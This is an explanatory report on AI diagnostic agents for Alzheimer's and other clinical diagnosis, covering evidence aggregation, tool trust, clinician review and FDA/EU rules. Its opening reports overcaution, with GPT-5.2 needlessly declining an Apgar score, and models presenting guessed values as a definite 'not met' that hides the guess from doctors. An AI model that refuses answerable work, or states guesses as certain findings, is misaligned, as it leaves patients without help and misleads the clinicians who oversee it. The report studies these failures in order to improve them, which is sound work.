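Some models abstained needlessly. GPT-5.2 declined to score a newborn on the Apgar scale because the record didn't mention muscle tone. The other items already came to 7, which is in the normal range, and muscle tone could only have added points. But premature answers were more common. With the simple prompt, the eight models scored an average of 88% when the missing items were irrelevant and 45% when they were decisive.

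In 102 of the 125 errors that a physician classified, the model had assumed plausible values for the missing items. Gemini 3 Pro did this for a man with pancreatitis whose record lacked four of the eight items. It decided that his illness wasn't severe, because at least three of the four missing items would have had to be abnormal for it to count as severe. That guess isn't absurd, and doctors make similar ones. The benchmark requires logical certainty, which is rare in medicine. The more serious fault is that the model answered "not met", so a doctor reading the answer can't see that it rests on a guess.

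Across models and prompts, better results on cases where the model should abstain tended to go with worse results on cases where it should give a diagnosis, as they did for Llama 4 Maverick. This suggests that prompts mostly change how often a model abstains, rather than helping it recognise when it should.

The same check on the range of outcomes works for the 72-year-old. Suppose that her record doesn't give the cut-off for the p-tau217 test. Her chance of amyloid is 76% if the test was 90% sensitive and 90% specific, but 33% if the laboratory used a cut-off as low as the one in the Roche prototype study. Both figures are above the threshold for a referral, below the threshold for the drug, and in the range where a spinal fluid test is worth having. The missing cut-off doesn't change any of these three decisions, so the agent can recommend the next step without waiting to find it out.

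### What the report should say

After the verdict in its sample case, *ADAgent* invited the user to share "additional clinical data or symptoms". That invitation would fit any patient. The prompt in *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatry benchmark, is more useful because it tells the model to state what is missing and to ask specific questions that would resolve the uncertainty. An agent should also say which decisions can go ahead. It should calculate its percentages from published error rates, since a model's own confidence is a poor guide to whether the evidence is sufficient. For the 72-year-old, the statement could read:

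> The positive p-tau217 blood test and the normal hippocampus on MRI give conflicting evidence about amyloid. The blood test is the stronger evidence, and a normal hippocampus is common in early disease. The chance of amyloid is about 76% if the blood test is 90% sensitive and specific, but could be as low as 33% if the laboratory used a low cut-off. The MoCA score of 25 is borderline and doesn't show whether she is impaired. The record lacks the p-tau217 concentration and cut-offs, the dates of the tests, and her kidney function. A referral to a memory clinic is reasonable now, but an amyloid-removing drug isn't. She should have a spinal fluid test before one is considered. If the chance of amyloid is now 76%, a positive result would raise it to about 98% and a negative result would lower it to about 29%. Whatever that test finds, she needs a full memory assessment to establish her clinical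 stage.

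## What makes aggregation more reliable?

An agent can misjudge the 72-year-old's results because it relies on the wrong tool, combines the numbers badly, or fails to detect that her blood test and scan conflict. The remedies developers have tried for these faults differ widely in the resources they require.

| Fault | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't know which tool to trust | Train it on cases with known answers | Labelled cases, computing time, and retraining when a tool changes |
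| It weighs results wrongly or inconsistently | Have a statistical model or fixed rule combine them | Patient data or published error rates |
| It overlooks conflicts | Detect them with a program and examine only those cases further | Errors on which the tools agree go unnoticed |
| It favours the wrong kind of evidence | Add instructions to the prompt | Almost nothing to write, but the effect is hard to predict |

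### Training an agent on its tools' mistakes

An agent can learn from practice how reliable its tools are. In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, Huai, Yang and Li (2026) trained a chest X-ray agent, TEA-CXA, this way. It runs on Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. Its two tools, MedGemma and Lingshu, are medical models that answer questions about an X-ray.

The training method is reinforcement learning. The agent answers each question several times, and each attempt scores 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, plus 0.1 for each of two formatting requirements that it meets. The training program then compares each attempt with the others on the same question:

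advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose the two tools disagree, and two of the agent's four attempts follow MedGemma, which is right, while the other two follow Lingshu. The scores are 1.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the agent more likely to follow MedGemma than before on similar questions. If all four attempts had followed Lingshu, their scores would have been equal and the agent would have learned nothing about which tool to trust. The prompt therefore has the agent pick a tool at random when the two disagree.

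Huai and colleagues trained and tested TEA-CXA on 618 multiple-choice questions from three collections, training on two-thirds of them and testing on the rest, in rotation. When the tools disagreed and one of them was right, TEA-CXA chose the right one in 63.8% of cases. Four combinations without this training did so in 46.6% to 57.5% of cases.

In one published case, TEA-CXA and an untrained agent got conflicting results from the same two tools, Lingshu and MedGemma. The untrained agent accepted Lingshu's detailed but wrong analysis, while TEA-CXA accepted MedGemma's answer, which was right but came with no explanation. Huai and colleagues think the extra detail led the untrained agent to accept Lingshu's analysis. That is plausible, but a single case can't establish it.

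The published percentages fit a total of 174 conflicts. Combined with each tool's accuracy on its own, they also show roughly how well a much simpler rule would have done:

| Collection | Conflicts | TEA-CXA | Best untrained combination | Always trusting Lingshu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad-Restruct | 26 | 69.2% | 57.7% | 62% |
| SLAKE | 29 | 89.7% | 86.2% | 79% |
| OpenI | 119 | 56.3% | 55.5% | 50% |
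| All | 174 | 63.8% | 57.5% | 56% |

Lingshu was the more accurate tool overall, and always trusting it would have worked about as well as the best untrained combination. TEA-CXA answered 13 more questions correctly than that rule would have. On OpenI, which supplied two-thirds of the conflicts, TEA-CXA's result is hard to distinguish from a coin toss. The training probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the 63.8% figure has a margin of error of about 7 points.

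Training TEA-CXA took eight high-end graphics processors. Huai and colleagues used only two tools, compared with AD-CARE's six, because training time rises markedly with each one. The agent also learns how its tools behave at the time of training. If a new version of MedGemma no longer made certain mistakes, TEA-CXA could keep rejecting its answers to those questions until someone retrained the agent. Huai and colleagues didn't test an updated tool. A table of error rates also goes out of date when a tool changes, but a developer can correct it by changing one number.

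A dementia version would also need correct answers to learn from. If those answers were ADNI's recorded diagnoses, the agent would learn to give more weight to the CDR than to any biomarker. Amyloid PET would therefore be a better source of answers for questions about pathology.

The scoring would also have to change. An agent trained on scores of 1 or 0 learns to pick a side and has no incentive to report a probability such as 76% or request a further test, such as a spinal fluid test. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) proposes a training method for general-purpose agents that rewards reliable confidence estimates as well as correct answers. It reports that tools such as web search made agents severely overconfident, while tools that run code reduced overconfidence.

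Telling an agent that accepts false search results to trust its tools less would take fewer resources than training it, but some agents already trust their tools too little and need the opposite instruction. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) audited more than 32,000 attempts at mathematics problems. In 40% to 60% of the wrong attempts, the model's own reasoning contradicted the tool's output, and in over half of the conflicts the model kept its own answer.

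### Leaving the calculation to a program

A language model can collect the diagnostic results, a statistical model or a fixed rule can combine them, and the language model can then explain the outcome.

In DiAbot, GPT-4o rates the patient's answers and a decision tree works out the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) stage. GPT-4o can affect the stage only through its ratings, which the patient sees before submitting them. GPT-4o's ratings matched Alshamlan's in 76 of 80 scripted interviews. Alshamlan wrote the scripts and was the only judge, so real interviews would probably be harder. People with dementia also tend to under-report their difficulties, and DiAbot doesn't yet interview a relative, which the official CDR requires.

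The tree was 99.86% accurate, getting about 6 of 3,987 test records wrong, but the rule for converting the ratings into a stage is public, and a program that applied it directly should make no mistakes. DiAbot also combines only CDR ratings, so it is evidence that the division of labour is practical, but not that this division resolves conflicts between a blood test and a scan.

Several studies have compared language models with statistical models on the same patient data. *REACT-LLM* (2025) tested 15 language models on seven clinical prediction tasks. Logistic regression and two methods based on decision trees were consistently among the best. A language model beat them only once, when Gemini 2 Flash scored 0.854 against 0.847 on one measure of one intensive care task. In *Integrating Machine Learning Ensembles and Large Language Models for Heart Disease Prediction* (2026), five statistical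 models combined by voting reached 95.8% accuracy. The language models did worse, and their results varied when the researchers repeated the same query.

By contrast, *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (2026) found that language models given structured records as text consistently outperformed statistical models in critical care, emergency triage and kidney transplant care. The format may explain part of the disagreement, because the language models in the heart disease study were much more accurate when given text instead of raw tables.

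The closest comparison for Alzheimer's disease is *Tabular LLMs for Interpretable Few-Shot Alzheimer's Disease Prediction with Multimodal Biomedical Data* (Kearney, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The study used PET, spinal fluid, MRI and APOE results from 333 ADNI participants, and left out cognitive scores because clinicians rely on them for the diagnosis. Its language model, TAP-GPT, was given the results of eight people with known diagnoses and then classified a ninth as normal or as having Alzheimer's disease. The best version had an F1 score of 0.89, where F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are right, and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression and the other statistical methods all scored lower.

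But the statistical methods had little to learn from besides those eight people, while TAP-GPT had already trained on about 130 others. The result suggests a language model can help when a clinic has very little data of its own, but it doesn't show that TAP-GPT would beat a regression trained on the same 130 people. TabPFN, a model built for small tables, kept improving as the number of examples rose towards 20, while TAP-GPT peaked at eight.

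TAP-GPT's explanations also contained basic errors. Some treated high glucose uptake on FDG-PET as a sign of Alzheimer's disease, when low uptake is, and some quoted another patient's values. A regression can also get the direction of an association wrong, especially when it is fitted to data from few patients, but a developer can see that error in the sign of one coefficient.

The evidence favours statistical combination when a developer has hundreds of suitable records, though the July 2026 result from critical care and transplant medicine leaves some doubt. With fewer records, a program can use published likelihood ratios, which need no local training data. Either way, the same inputs always give the same answer, and a doctor can see how much each result counted.

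### Examining only the disputed results

A program can also decide when the language model should get involved. Zhan, Cai and colleagues, in *CARE-Agent*, predict which categories of diagnosis a hospital patient will have at the next visit. Two statistical models read the codes from earlier visits and give each category a probability. If both probabilities are on the same side of 50%, the language model stays out of it. If they are on opposite sides, it reads a summary of the patient's history and answers yes or no. The final score is

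(p₁ + p₂ + α × answer) / 3

where p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities, the answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and α is 1 for disputed categories and 0 for the rest.

Having a language model settle disputed categories was more accurate than averaging the same two models. Among the ten highest-ranked categories, the share that were correct rose by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on the models and the dataset. With the small model Qwen3-8B, this method took about a tenth of the time the language model needed to do the whole task alone. Zhan and colleagues don't report accuracy on the disputed categories separately, so it is unclear how often the language model settled a dispute correctly.

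The formula is flawed because it divides by three even when the language model contributes nothing. If both statistical models give a category 90%, its score is 0.60. If they give another category 60% and 40% and the language model answers yes, its score is 0.67, so the disputed category ranks higher. A developer who copied this design could fix the problem by dividing by two when there is no dispute.

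The definition of a conflict is also crude, because it counts probabilities of 49% and 51% as a conflict but 51% and 99% as agreement. Comparing how far each result moves the log odds, and in which direction, would work better for diagnostic tests. Even then, results could agree and still be wrong. If the 72-year-old had moved during her MRI, two programs could make the same error in measuring her hippocampus, and a conflict detector would not flag it.

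*CXRAgent* describes a chest X-ray agent that checks every tool before it looks for conflicts. Its central language model compares each tool's statement with the X-ray, lists the visible signs for and against it, and rates its confidence in the statement as high, medium or low. After a low rating, it tries a different tool. It answers clear cases directly and sends others to a team of simulated specialists. These are the accuracies on a benchmark of X-ray questions:

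| Components | GPT-4o | Qwen-VL-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| With tools | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| With tools and the check | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| With tools, the check and the team | 66.3% | 67.0% |

The tools barely helped GPT-4o until the agent checked their outputs. A harsher experiment shows the limits of checking. For questions with four possible diagnoses, the researchers presented all four as tool outputs, so three were always wrong. Together, these outputs carry no information about which answer is right, so the agent should ignore them. On one set of X-rays, GPT-4o scored 49.7% with no tools, 42.0% with the four outputs and 46.2% with the outputs and the check. Across both models and both sets of X-rays, the check recovered between a quarter and all of the accuracy lost to the misleading outputs.

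The model that checks the tools' findings can also misread the X-ray. In one published failure, a tool reported fluid around both lungs. The model rated the claim as plausible but uncertain, then repeated it in the final report. The radiologist's report mentioned possible fluid only on the left.

An aggregator like AD-CARE's couldn't use this check directly, because it doesn't look at the MRI and a blood test has no image. The nearest equivalent would be comparing each result with the rest of the record, such as the test date, the units and the patient's kidney function. *CXRAgent* acknowledges that the extra steps may be too slow for a busy X-ray department, but a memory clinic can easily wait another minute.

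A language model can't introduce errors into clear dementia cases if it has no part in deciding them. This is a better reason to limit its role than saving money. Hou and colleagues spent $70.32 in total on their most expensive language model, or about 1.4 cents per case if that covered all 5,195 ADNI cases.

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest way to make aggregation more reliable is to tell the aggregator how to weigh the evidence. *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash et al., 2026) describes a system that questions a simulated patient up to 20 times and then names the disease. In one version, a language model called the selector receives two lists of possible diagnoses. Another language model writes one from the whole conversation. The other comes from a medical database that matches symptoms to diseases and does not use test results. The prompt tells the selector to "prioritize objective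 data", such as laboratory results and scans, and to give clinical evidence more weight than agreement between the lists.

Adding the database and the selector lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 51.7%. The selector gave too much weight to the database's suggestions and often stopped the questioning too soon. In another version, ten simulated doctors proposed diagnoses to a selector instructed not to count votes. Repeated suggestions still inflated the selector's confidence, and accuracy fell to 51.1%.

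The complete system did better, with 57.4% accuracy, and removing either component lowered that by more than a percentage point. Sanghvi and colleagues think the components correct each other's errors. But they didn't test the instruction about objective data by itself, so it's unclear whether it helped.

The effect of an instruction can also depend on when the model receives it. Sanghvi and colleagues told the system to ask questions that would distinguish between its leading diagnoses. Accuracy was 34.7% when it started doing this at the second question and 52.8% when it waited until the tenth. The gains also depended on the model. The complete system improved on the simplest version by 10.3 points with GPT-4o, for which the researchers had designed it, but by only 2.3 points with Grok 4.1 and 3.0 with DeepSeek-V3.2.

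An aggregator could follow the instruction perfectly and still go wrong. The 72-year-old's blood test and MRI are both objective, so the instruction doesn't determine which should count for more. If the aggregator doubled the weight of both, it would square their likelihood ratios. The odds would become 0.67 × 81 × 0.28, or about 15. Her probability of amyloid would rise from 76% to 94% without any new test, putting it above the 80% threshold for the antibody drug in the earlier example.

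The instruction could also cause the agent to miss a second disease. Suppose an older man has a positive amyloid scan and tells his doctor that he sees children in the room who aren't there. His hallucinations are the main clue to Lewy body disease, but his account of them is subjective, unlike the scan. Reports from patients and their families also provide much of the evidence for clinical stage.

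Instructions that describe a procedure are safer than ones that name a favoured source. Yang and colleagues wrote several for agents that search the web. One is to follow up a conflict with a substantially different search for independent counterevidence. Another is to state the competing claims and the basis for each. For the 72-year-old, the first instruction would mean requesting a spinal fluid test instead of running the volume program again.

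A program can also enforce some instructions, as the quotation check in Feng and colleagues' control layer does.

### Combining the remedies for one patient

The best-supported arrangement is to have a program do the calculation and to add a simple check for conflicts. No published study appears to have tested the two together in dementia. For the 72-year-old, the combination could work as follows.

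The language model reads the patient's record and fills in a form. It enters a MoCA score of 25, a positive p-tau217 result, a normal hippocampal volume and one copy of APOE ε4. It leaves blank anything the record doesn't contain, such as the p-tau217 concentration or her years of education.

The program then looks up the error rates and repeats the earlier calculation, counting APOE ε4 only in the prior, to get a 76% chance of amyloid. It handles the MoCA score separately, with a fixed rule that any score from 24 to 26 calls for fuller testing. If the laboratory switches to a different p-tau217 test, the developer updates one row of the table. If the clinic collects data on a few hundred patients who have had all the tests and an amyloid PET scan, a regression trained on that data can replace the table.

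Next, the program compares the blood test with the scan. The results conflict, so it asks the language model only to search the record for anything that would make either result less reliable. Suppose the model finds a diagnosis of kidney disease, and the table gives the blood test a false-positive rate of 20% in such patients instead of 10% (the 20% is invented). The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 4.5, and her chance of amyloid falls to 62%. A spinal fluid test is worthwhile at either probability, so the recommendation doesn't change.

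The language model then writes the report, and the program checks that every figure in it matches the calculation.

The form is the weak point. If the language model entered "negative" for the blood test by mistake, the program would calculate a 4% chance of amyloid. It also wouldn't flag a conflict, because a negative blood test and a normal hippocampus agree. The form should show the original line from the laboratory report beside each entry, so a doctor can compare them before the program runs.

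## Does a clinician's review catch the agent's errors?

AD-CARE and Cerebra both leave the final diagnosis to a doctor, who is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes. In both developers' studies, doctors were more accurate with the agent than without it, but neither team reported how the doctors did on the cases that the agent got wrong. Experiments in other fields of medicine that did measure this found that doctors sometimes abandon a correct answer when an AI contradicts it, at rates that vary widely.

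### Five doctors with AD-CARE

Hou and colleagues drew 100 cases at random from ADNI and gave them to two neurologists and three radiologists. Each doctor diagnosed all 100 cases alone from the MRI, test scores and other data, then reviewed them again with AD-CARE's report. The doctors could accept, change or reject the agent's label.

| Reader | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AD-CARE | Median speed-up |
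|---|---|---|---|
| Junior neurologist | 69% | 79% | 3.4 times |
| Senior neurologist | 77% | 83% | 5.1 times |
| Junior radiologist | 69% | 80% | 1.9 times |
| Intermediate radiologist | 71% | 81% | 1.2 times |
| Senior radiologist | 76% | 85% | 2.0 times |

Across all five, the median reading time fell from 59.1 to 23.4 seconds per case.

Every doctor read the cases alone first and with the agent second, on the same day. Having already seen each case would have made them faster in the second session, and perhaps more accurate, even without the agent. Tiredness may have had the opposite effect. The time saving is probably exaggerated, by an unknown amount. A fairer design would have half the doctors start with the agent and leave several weeks between the sessions.

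The accuracy figures also don't show whether the doctors corrected the agent or followed it. With the agent, they averaged 81.6%. AD-CARE's own accuracy across ADNI was 80.4%, so a doctor who copied every label would probably have scored about the same. Suppose the agent was right in 80 of the 100 cases. A doctor who accepted all 80 correct labels and fixed 2 of the 20 wrong ones would score 82. A doctor who fixed 12 of the wrong labels but rejected 10 correct ones would also score 82, despite catching six times as many of the agent's errors.

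Hou and colleagues could distinguish between these possibilities without a new study, because they have 500 pairs of readings, and the agent's label was probably wrong in about 100 of them.

ADNI's labels are a problem here too. The CDR alone would match roughly 80% of them, more than any of the five doctors matched without the agent. If the case files included the CDR, some of the gain may have come from the agent steering doctors towards ADNI's way of assigning labels rather than from better readings of scans or blood tests.

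### Six doctors with Cerebra

Liu and colleagues used a stronger design, in which three neurologists and three primary care doctors each judged 40 patients' risk of being diagnosed with dementia within three years. Each doctor used Cerebra's dashboard for 20 patients and worked without it for the other 20. No doctor saw the same patient twice, and the researchers randomised whether the cases with the dashboard came first or second.

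Accuracy rose 17.5 points, from 65.8% to 83.3%. Most of the gain came from sensitivity, which rose from 58.0% to 87.8%, while specificity rose only from 73.5% to 78.7%. The gain in accuracy would be smaller in practice because half of the study's patients were high-risk, whereas only about 5.5% of the NYU Langone test records for three-year forecasts ended in a dementia diagnosis. At that rate, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would raise accuracy by about 6.6 points.

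Liu and colleagues call patients "high risk" or "low risk" but do not make clear whether these labels are based on what later happened or on a predicted score. If they chose patients with very high and very low scores, they may have left out many patients with conflicting records.

The doctors were also more confident with the dashboard, but the study doesn't report their confidence separately for right and wrong answers, or their accuracy when Cerebra's score was misleading. They judged the evidence on the dashboard accurate in 62.5% of responses, so they evidently noticed some flaws. That doesn't show whether they would reject a wrong risk score.

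### When the advice is wrong

The most informative experiment is from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, the physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer and cited sources from an AI system called CORA. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, then gave a final answer. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from 2025.

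Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also make it possible to separate CORA's right answers from its wrong ones:

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 73% | 52% |
| Physicians after seeing CORA's answer | 90% | 34% |

CORA alone was right in 87.5% of these decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying its answer every time. Their review did catch some errors. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases.

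Physicians kept their own right answer much more often when they judged that none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer (23 of 25 cases) than when they judged that at least one did (8 of 23). Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the sources at random, so a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to rate its sources as supportive. Still, the physicians had to assess every source before answering, which is more checking than most would do in a busy clinic.

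CORA's right answers raised the physicians' accuracy by 16 points, and its wrong ones lowered it by 18. If physicians kept reacting this way, CORA would improve their accuracy on average as long as it was wrong in fewer than roughly 47% of cases. A dementia agent could easily stay below that error rate overall but exceed it when results conflict. For example, an agent that was right in only 42% of conflicting cases, which is compatible with AD-CARE's overall accuracy, would lower physicians' accuracy on those cases by about 4 points.

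Training doctors to use AI may not ensure that they catch its errors. Akhtar (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, registered a randomised trial in which every doctor first completed a course that included how to evaluate a language model's output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. For one group, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six suggestions. That group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free suggestions, according to a summary by Patel. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 23 percentage points.

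Two studies of pathologists' work had conflicting results. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one, so on this measure the AI did more harm than good. Time pressure didn't make the wrong changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

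*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a much better result from a randomised crossover trial. The lung model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and its wrong advice did harm in 12 of those 120 (10%), compared with 17 of 92 (18%) for CORA. The lung model was also wrong far less often than CORA, which reduced harm more than the pathologists' greater resistance to wrong advice did.

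Explaining an AI's recommendation doesn't reliably protect clinicians from its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy even when the AI displayed a visual explanation.

### Disagreement that doctors can see

A doctor is more likely to question a diagnosis if the report shows where the evidence conflicts. In *Within the MDT Room*, Kuai, Xu and colleagues (2026) had eight clinicians try a system in which several language models play hospital specialists and debate a rare disease. Seven found disagreement between the agents valuable but hard to spot. One said that a dissenting colleague interrupts in a real meeting, but the system put opposing views in neighbouring paragraphs, where they were easy to miss.

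The researchers then built MDTRoom, which displays the same kind of debate as a workspace. The patient's results stay on screen, and coloured labels show which agents relied on each one and for which diagnosis. If two agents draw different conclusions from the same result, that result gets a "Conflict" label. A separate panel lists the conflicts, and the doctor can send a correction to one agent without restarting the debate.

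Twelve participants used MDTRoom for one case and a plain transcript for another. On a seven-point scale, they rated their ability to see why conflicts arose and which were unresolved at 5.58 with MDTRoom and 3.25 with the transcript. They also found MDTRoom less mentally demanding. Nine of them said that with the transcript they read the agents' reasoning first and then looked for the data behind it, while with MDTRoom they started from the data and formed their own view.

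These are opinions, and Kuai and colleagues didn't report whether the participants reached the right diagnosis more often. Confidence in the diagnosis barely changed. Ten of the twelve participants were 27 or younger, so experienced specialists might react differently.

MDTRoom changes the label from "Conflict" to "Resolved" when the agents stop disagreeing, and the doctor can move on. This could backfire, because teams of language models often reach agreement without rechecking any evidence. The label should change only when a new test, a corrected reading or a specific fact in the record has settled the disagreement, and it should show which one did.

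### What the doctor needs on the page

For the 72-year-old, a report could put this line above the diagnosis: "Unresolved: the blood test and the MRI point in opposite directions on amyloid." The results could follow in a table, before any explanation:

| Result | What it suggests | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| p-tau217 positive | Amyloid is more likely | Strong evidence if the test is 90% sensitive and specific, weak at a low cut-off; the cut-off is missing |
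| Hippocampus normal | Amyloid is somewhat less likely | Weak evidence, because a normal volume is common in early disease |
| MoCA 25 | Impairment is uncertain; almost no information about amyloid | About a 40% chance of a normal score on a retest |
| One copy of APOE ε4 | Higher risk of amyloid | Already counted in the starting estimate |

The last column matters most if the agent is wrong. A report that listed only the positive blood test and a guideline that endorses p-tau217 would look well supported, and CORA's wrong answers were persuasive because they looked well supported too. Seeing that the cut-off is missing gives her doctor a specific reason to doubt the conclusion and something to ask the laboratory.

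The position of the warning matters too, because a doctor who spends 23 seconds on a case may never reach a note about conflicting evidence on the second page. Hou and colleagues didn't test whether AD-CARE's list of contrary evidence helped doctors reject wrong labels.

A developer could test this by planting errors in some reports and randomly including or omitting the conflict line. Doctors should record their own diagnosis before they see the agent's, as they did with CORA, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the agent led them to change a right diagnosis to a wrong one. A hospital could keep having doctors record their diagnosis first after it adopts an agent, at least for a sample of patients.

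### US and EU rules

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document issued on 29 January, sets out four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as genetic sequences.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
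- It supports a health professional's decisions.
- It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, and so not rely primarily on it.

AD-CARE measures MRI scans and reads files of genetic variants, so those functions fail the first criterion and count as devices. An aggregator that received only typed scores and finished laboratory results might be exempt if it met the other three criteria. The guidance also accommodates agents that write a single diagnosis. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA won't enforce device requirements on software merely because it gives one clinically appropriate recommendation.

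Frier Levitt, another law firm, explains that to make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended patients, the required inputs and, in plain language, how they developed and validated the algorithm. An article in the National Law Review adds that the software should show relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown. The missing p-tau217 cut-off would be an example. A second article there says the FDA also considers how much time the doctor has and how automated the software is. But the fourth criterion is about what the developer intends the software to make possible, and as worded it doesn't require evidence that doctors catch errors. The FDA's website still listed the January guidance as final in September 2026.

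Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output, and override them. These duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported that amendments postponing the Act's obligations for high-risk systems were in force by 29 July. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to a timetable from the law firm Cooley. Developers who sell a diagnostic agent in the EU as a medical device must still follow the existing medical-device rules.
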